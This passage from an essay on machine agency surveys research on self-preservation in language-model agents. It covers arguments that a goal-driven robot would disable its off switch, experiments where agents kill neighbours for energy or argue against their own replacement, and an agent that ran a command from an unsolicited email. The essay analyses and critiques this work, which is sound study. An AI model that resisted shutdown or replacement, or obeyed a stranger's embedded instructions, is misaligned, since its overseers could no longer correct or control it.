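A defender of the tortoise could say that it does this too. Its light cell guides it to the hutch, the hutch recharges the battery, and the battery powers the light cell. This is a real circle, and it maintains a condition that Walter would otherwise have had to look after. But Sachs requires a circle that keeps the parts in existence, and this one only keeps them running. The battery doesn't produce the light cell, and recharging it can't replace a burnt-out valve.

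López-Díaz and Gershenson propose measuring something similar. They consider the parts of a system that connect a signal to an effect, as a steering gear connects a sound to a turn of the rudder, and weight each part by how much it matters to the system's survival. The score is the share of the total weight that belongs to working parts the system itself produces or maintains. If a robot had four equally important parts of this kind and could make replacements for one of them, it would score 0.25. The tortoise would score 0. They regard the formula as a first approximation and warn that no single number can establish agency.

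López-Díaz and Gershenson reach a conclusion about present machines that is close to Jonas's. An ordinary artefact may control itself in sophisticated ways, but its repair, its goals and the meaning of its signals remain "externally anchored", because people provide them. A trained language model by itself does not make or maintain its hardware, its energy supply or its standards of success. Unlike Jonas, they do not think all machines must be like this. A language model could become part of a larger embodied system that maintained its own sensors and controls and regenerated the structures it depended on. Any claim to agency would then apply to the whole system, not the model.

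Whether such a system maintained itself would depend on where its boundary was drawn. A factory can build robots without being autonomous, as López-Díaz and Gershenson note, because someone else may supply the factory. Suppose robots maintained a data centre, generated its electricity and made their own spare parts, while programs running there directed them. No single robot would rebuild itself, just as no single cell does everything that keeps a fox alive. If the robots stopped working, the whole system would gradually wear out and could not be restarted from its own resources. Jonas's claim that a machine exists whether it runs or rests would then apply to this system only in the sense that it applies to a dried tardigrade.

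He could still say that the system, like a flame, has needs but no concern. But he would need a reason that did not also apply to a bacterium, and so far the only difference left would be that we are related to the bacterium. Proteins and descent play no part in Sachs's argument or the three questions.

Nobody has built a machine with needs of its own, partly for practical reasons. The owner of a vacuum cleaner wants to be able to switch it off, replace its battery and leave it in a cupboard over the summer. A vacuum cleaner with needs of its own would have to keep feeding itself during that time.

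## Self-preservation in language-model agents

Jonas wrote in 1953 that a machine has nothing corresponding to the instinct of self-preservation. His main example, a torpedo, fits this claim because it destroys itself when it succeeds. Some researchers now expect capable machines to protect themselves, and their argument doesn't depend on a machine being alive or caring about anything.

### A reason to keep running

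In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a robot whose only goal is to play chess well will resist being turned off unless its designers take precautions, because it can't play chess while it is off. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the point, arguing that almost any final goal gives an agent a reason to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been turned off.

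Suppose the robot has a 90 percent chance of delivering the coffee if it stays on, and there is a 20 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it first disables its off switch, and the delay lowers its chance of success to 0.88, disabling the switch is still the better plan, even though the calculation includes no value for the robot itself.

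Alexander Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If we know nothing about its reward, each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. The results apply to agents that maximise their reward, and training often produces agents that don't, as it did in CoinRun. There are also exceptions, such as when a second robot with a 95 percent chance of delivering the coffee is ready to take over, and the first serves its goal best by letting somebody switch it off.

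Jonas derived an animal's goals from its concern for its own existence, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom start with a goal and derive from it a reason to go on existing. A fox hunts to stay alive, so it gains nothing when another fox eats the hare. A robot told to fetch coffee stays on to fetch it because somebody wants it, and once the coffee is on the desk, the robot has no further reason to stay on.

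Jonas could accept this argument and say that the robot protects itself for the same reason it avoids spilling the cup. But he would have to narrow his claim, because a machine could then behave as if it had the instinct, and would lack only an interest in survival for its own sake.

### Eight models on a grid

Language models might also protect themselves because they learned from the writing of people who wanted to live. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put such models in a simulated world where they could starve. They adapted it from Sugarscape, a 1990s computer model in which simple agents compete for sugar on a grid.

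The grid was 30 by 30 squares, and each agent could see only the five-by-five block around it. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying put used 1. An agent gained 50 units by stepping onto an energy source and could use 150 to create an offspring. It could also give energy to nearby agents, or kill one and take its energy. The prompt contained these rules, including "If your energy drops below zero, you die", but no goal. At every step the agent was prompted for its "thoughts and feelings" and then for an action.

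In the first experiments, energy was plentiful. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami thought this suggested an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But each prompt ended with a list of six possible actions that included "reproduce", so the agents' choosing it is weak evidence of a drive.

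They then placed two agents side by side on a grid with no energy sources, each with 20 units of energy. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, and one that kept moving would last about 10. They ran this test on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and repeated it with one extra sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

In another experiment, a single agent was told to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. In one version, it had to cross a poison zone and was warned that it would die soon after entering. In the control version, which had a safe path, seven of the eight models always complied, and GPT-4o-mini complied half the time.

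| Model | Attacked when starving | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared when starving | Complied despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
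| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami concluded that these were "genuine survival instincts" in at least some of the models. The samples appear small for such a conclusion, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model in each condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap that large would still occur about 8 percent of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, their discussion and their table report opposite effects of the game sentence.

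The two tests also give conflicting results about which models want to survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away energy it needed but usually refused to enter the poison. If each model had a single drive to survive, strong or weak, the models that killed for energy should also have avoided the poison.

Refusing to enter the poison does not show that a model put survival ahead of its task. An agent that dies on the way can't collect the treasure, so an agent whose only goal was the treasure might also stay out. The models that always complied got about 7 squares north on average when there was poison, compared with 13 or 14 when the path was safe. The attacks are harder to explain this way, because the starving agents had no task that surviving would help them complete.

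### Survival for a group, and for money

Unlike the grid experiment, *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) varied the agents' goal. Five small language models earned energy by answering exam questions correctly and used energy to generate text. Each call used 0.015 × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) × the square root of the model's size, so 1,000 tokens used 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 units for a model of size 9. A model that ran out stopped, but another could restart it by donating energy. The prompt made staying active the agents' main motivation. Some runs added the goal of maximising the agent's own energy, and others added the goal of maximising the group's total energy.

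In the basic version, agents with the selfish goal never donated. The three smaller models lasted all 30 rounds in every run, and the two larger ones always ran out. Under the group goal, one of the smaller models used 29 percent of its actions to donate and ran out in two of the five runs. Nearly all the donations went to the two larger models, which earned less than half of what they spent, so the donors weakened the group as well as themselves. Hansen and colleagues use "survival" only by analogy, since a model that stops is not dead.

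Changing one sentence of the prompt made agents that had kept all their energy give it away until they became inactive, although the prompt still told them to stay active. We should expect this if self-preservation in these models depends on the goal they are given. But the donors may have misjudged how much energy they would need, rather than chosen to sacrifice themselves.

Masumori and Ikegami have since run the experiment outside the simulation. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six language-model agents with internet access, long-term memory and a budget of 600 dollars. Using the models cost money, and the researchers treated an empty budget as death. None of the agents earned enough to keep going, so the researchers gave them an allowance of 15 dollars a day. On the 85th day, an agent called sami, which had published a book of its own essays, sold one copy for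 5 dollars.

Masumori and colleagues started with software that instructed the model not to pursue self-preservation. They removed the instruction and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". The agents then did much more without being prompted, but the researchers say they cannot separate this increase from the effect of the new description.

Researchers found that a model which is good at solving assigned problems is markedly worse at finding and solving the problems that would keep it running. A fox, by contrast, feeds itself well but is hard to train. The result is only weak evidence against the idea that these agents have a strong drive to survive, because many websites present obstacles that a person would not face, such as requiring a phone number or a test to prove that the user is human.

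### Imitation, means or concern

There are at least three ways to explain a language model that acts to keep itself running. It may be imitating human writing, in which people in danger of starving fight, share or beg. It may be staying in operation in order to complete its task. Or it may be concerned about its own existence in something like Jonas's sense. Tests in which models acted to avoid shutdown do not show which explanation is correct, and critics have suggested that the models were merely facing conflicting instructions.

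Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour they saw to human text. Their prompt encouraged it by mentioning dying and killing and by asking about feelings. They tried replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and the models behaved in much the same way. But they kept the rule about dying, so they did not test what a model would do if the prompt said only that a process would end. In *TerraLingua* (2026), another simulated world where agents die when their energy runs out, one agent described taking energy from another as "self-defense". An agent playing a character in a story might say this, and so might an agent that wanted to live.

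Several experiments could help to separate the explanations:

- Keep the rules of the world the same and describe them without any words for life or death. A model that is imitating survival stories should change its behaviour, and a model that needs to keep running for its task should not.
- Keep the wording the same and arrange that another system will finish the task if the agent stops. An agent that was protecting itself only for the sake of the task should stop resisting. Kenton and colleagues proposed the same kind of test to separate their mouse's ends from its means.
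- Train a model on text without stories of people trying to survive, and give it a task that it can complete only by staying on. If it still protects itself, it cannot have copied this from such stories. The experiment would be expensive, and the stories would be hard to remove completely.

If a model kept protecting itself through all of these changes, we would have good evidence that it aims to keep running as an end in itself. That would still not be concern in Jonas's sense, because the agent would also need to have something to lose. The CoinRun agent moved right for no further reason that anyone could find, and continuing to run might be another goal of this kind, which training produced and nobody chose. The model's own statements about wanting to live would not settle the matter either.

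### Which self?

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, examined what a model is protecting when it seems to protect itself. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company is deciding whether to replace one AI system with another that scores up to 5 points higher on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. Because the scores didn't change, a model that judged only by them should have given the same advice both times.

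Many models judged the same two systems differently depending on which one they were assigned to be. As the system in use, they argued that switching would be risky and expensive. As the replacement, they dismissed these costs and stressed the improvement. Most of the 23 models reversed themselves in this way in more than 40 percent of the scenarios, with rates ranging from 3.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of xAI's Grok 4. When asked to compare the two systems as outsiders, models gave answers closer to those they had given as the replacement, so most of the distortion came from their bias toward the system in use when they were in that role.

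This is hard to see as concern for the model's own existence, because the same trained network defended the system in use in one conversation and argued for getting rid of it in the next. It was defending the role that the prompt had given it. Migliarini and colleagues make no claim about underlying motives, and by "self" they mean only the identity that a model has in a given context.

Someone could reply that the concern belongs to the role and not to the network, and that each conversation produces a new character who wants to go on. We would then need to know what ending a character consists in. At least three things might count as the agent, and a shutdown affects each of them differently:

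- The weights are a file. Shutting down a program that uses them leaves them unchanged, and there are usually many copies.
- The running process ends often, whether or not anyone shuts it down. A language model computes only while it is producing a reply, so between messages nothing is running that could be concerned about anything.
- The memory of a particular agent can be unique. If somebody deleted sami's files, sami would be gone, although the model it runs on would go on working for other people.

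The memory is the most promising of these. An OpenLife agent's model remembers nothing between wakings, so the software gives it files the agent wrote earlier about who it is and how to act, which the agent then revises for the next time. One agent at first woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it chose the name sami and rewrote the file describing itself around a greeting to the next self to wake.

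The agent's activity produces the files and the files shape its activity, which resembles the self-maintaining habits that Barandiaran modelled. But Jonas said that a feedback machine exists whether it runs or rests, and that is true of sami. When the money runs out, the files stay on the disk. If somebody paid for another day a year later, the agent would carry on from the last entry. A dried tardigrade can also wait to be revived, but it deteriorates in the meantime, whereas the files last as long as somebody looks after the disk. Masumori and colleagues equate an empty budget with death, but this is a rule they chose for their experiment.

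Copying creates a further difficulty. Suppose an AI travel agent's memory is copied after 50 messages, and the original books a flight while the copy books a hotel. If the company then stops the copy, only the work on the hotel is lost. No animal has been in this position, so Jonas had no reason to ask whether a creature's concern for itself would extend to its duplicates. The argument from goals answers this question clearly. Bostrom points out that software agents may put little value on any particular copy of themselves, because another copy with the same goals will do as well.

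A result from Migliarini and colleagues fits this answer. In one model, telling the system in use that its replacement was a further-trained version of itself lowered the rate of reversals from 33 to 17 percent when the model reasoned at length before answering, and from 77 to 68 percent when it did not. But imitation of people could also explain the result, since people tend to yield more willingly to a child or a student than to a rival.

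The OpenLife agents developed an "Escape Pod" protocol, which requires the group to agree that the computer hosting an agent has permanently failed before a copy of that agent may start elsewhere. Foxes don't need such a rule because they can't be copied, but it makes sense for agents that can be copied and that try to keep only one of each running.

### Whether the agents have ends of their own

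Jaeger (2023) defends a position close to Jonas's in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. He argues that an organism makes and maintains itself, so its first goal, which nobody gave it, is to go on existing. People give an algorithm its target and the environment it runs in, so it always acts on somebody else's behalf. He concludes that machines have no drive to preserve themselves, that agency requires this drive, and that general intelligence requires agency.

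The phrase "on somebody else's behalf" is too strong, since learned controllers can pursue goals that nobody intended. Jaeger replies that designers who specify the target indirectly, through training data, have still programmed a language model to complete text. But a goal that originates in somebody's plan doesn't necessarily belong to that person. A hen's hunger is its own, even if a farmer bred the hen. Jaeger's stronger point is that an algorithm does not make itself, which is true of all the agents in these experiments.

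Jaeger's last step depends on his definition of general intelligence, which includes setting one's own goals. By that definition, a system without its own goals lacks general intelligence, however much it can do. This doesn't limit how well such a system might plan, write software or run a business for somebody else.

A second argument against these agents concerns consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, trace long-standing objections to computationalism, the view that a mind consists in running the right computation. They argue that a computation is a description of a physical process, and that someone has to decide where the system begins and ends and which physical states count as which symbols. The description differs from the process as a map differs from its territory. The philosopher John Searle remarked in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm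 does not make anyone wet. On this reasoning, an agent on a simulated grid does not starve when a number labelled "energy" reaches zero.

But a chess program really beats its opponent, and an agent that copied itself to another machine to escape deletion would really be there. Searle's example doesn't settle whether concern is more like rain, which a computer can only simulate, or more like winning at chess, which it can actually do. If concern includes feeling, as Jonas suggested in his 1991 lecture, Bishop and Nasuto support him, because they think consciousness depends on processes rooted in metabolism. If concern means only regulating one's own survival, their argument has little bearing on it. They also leave open the possibility that a machine with the right physical organisation could be conscious.

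Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, place language models between agents and mere instruments. They use three conditions for agency that Barandiaran proposed with Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde in 2009. An agent must be a product of its own activity, generate its own norms, and be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. They conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. They still consider it more than an instrument like a hammer, and call it a "library-that-talks", which can take part in conversation and carry out tasks that people have given a purpose.

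Agents like sami come closer to meeting the first condition than chatbots do, because sami writes the files that define it. But it did not produce the model, the computer or most of the software it runs on, and Masumori and colleagues do not claim that their system produces itself as a cell does.

By contrast, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) that we describe a system along several dimensions instead of asking whether it has agency or lacks it. These are how goal-directed it is, how autonomous it is, how much it can affect the world directly, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons. A language-model agent may plan much further ahead than a bacterium but be far less autonomous, so there may be no good answer to which is more of an agent.

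Dung's five ratings compare machines better than a yes-or-no test does, and they explain why people who look at different abilities disagree so much. Jonas could accept all five and still ask whether failure matters to the system, since none of them measures that.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on leading theories of belief and desire, a state counts as a desire because of what it leads the system to do, and that a language agent's stored plans and goals play this role. They add that a creature with desires can be better or worse off depending on whether it gets what it wants. If they are right, the simulated character who planned a Valentine's Day party had a stake in whether anyone came even though she could not starve, just as Zeus has a stake in whether his son lives even though he himself cannot die.

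This argument is the most direct challenge to Jonas's view, because it accepts that purposes require a stake but denies that a stake requires need. Its weak point is that such desires are easy to change. Suppose a character wants guests at her party and nobody comes. A programmer could send her guests, or could edit one line of the file so that she wanted an evening alone. The edit would make the world match her desire, but it would be odd to say that it had done her any good. A disappointed human host may also decide that she preferred a quiet night, but her tiredness and loneliness limit what she can come to want. Nothing comparable limits what a programmer can write in the file.

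Defenders of language agents can correctly answer that training also gives a model tendencies that one edit cannot remove, and researchers test for them in experiments on self-preservation. But nobody has found one that, when frustrated, leaves the model worse off in any way beyond an unmet desire. For Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, an unmet desire is enough to make the model worse off, while Jonas would look for some further loss.

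### Competent without stakes

Jonas's argument that machines have no purposes of their own does not show that they cannot be dangerous. A homing torpedo can sink a ship without caring whether it does. Russell's robot likewise does not need to care about itself to disable its off switch, because doing so raises its chance of delivering the coffee from 0.72 to 0.88. Jaeger denies that algorithms are agents at all, but still wants attention paid to the dangers of existing systems.

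A machine with nothing of its own to lose can be harder to control. An electric fence keeps a fox out because a shock hurts, and the threat of prison restrains some thieves, but neither would deter such a machine. Its owners could still influence it through its goal, for instance by ensuring that a coffee-fetching robot would fail to get the coffee if it disabled its off switch.

Agents also cause harm by having too little purpose of their own. One of the OpenLife agents received an unsolicited email containing a key for an online service and used it to run a command before checking who had sent it. A stranger's request was enough to get the agent to act, though nothing serious followed.

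Whether these agents have concern matters for how we should treat them. If switching off sami took something from it, its owners would have a reason to hesitate. Otherwise, they need to consider only the people involved.

The reason a model resists replacement also matters for safety, because each reason calls for a different remedy. If the model is imitating people, developers can change the wording of its instructions or the text it learns from. If it resists as a means of finishing its task, they can assure it that the task will be finished. Neither remedy is likely to work if it resists out of concern for its own continued operation.

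A low rate of resistance does not prove that a remedy has worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of reversals, but when Migliarini and colleagues used real products, it agreed to be replaced by nearly any competitor, including some with lower scores. It may have been deferring rather than judging which model was better. The researchers warn developers not to train models to score well on their test, because that could hide the behaviour without removing its cause.
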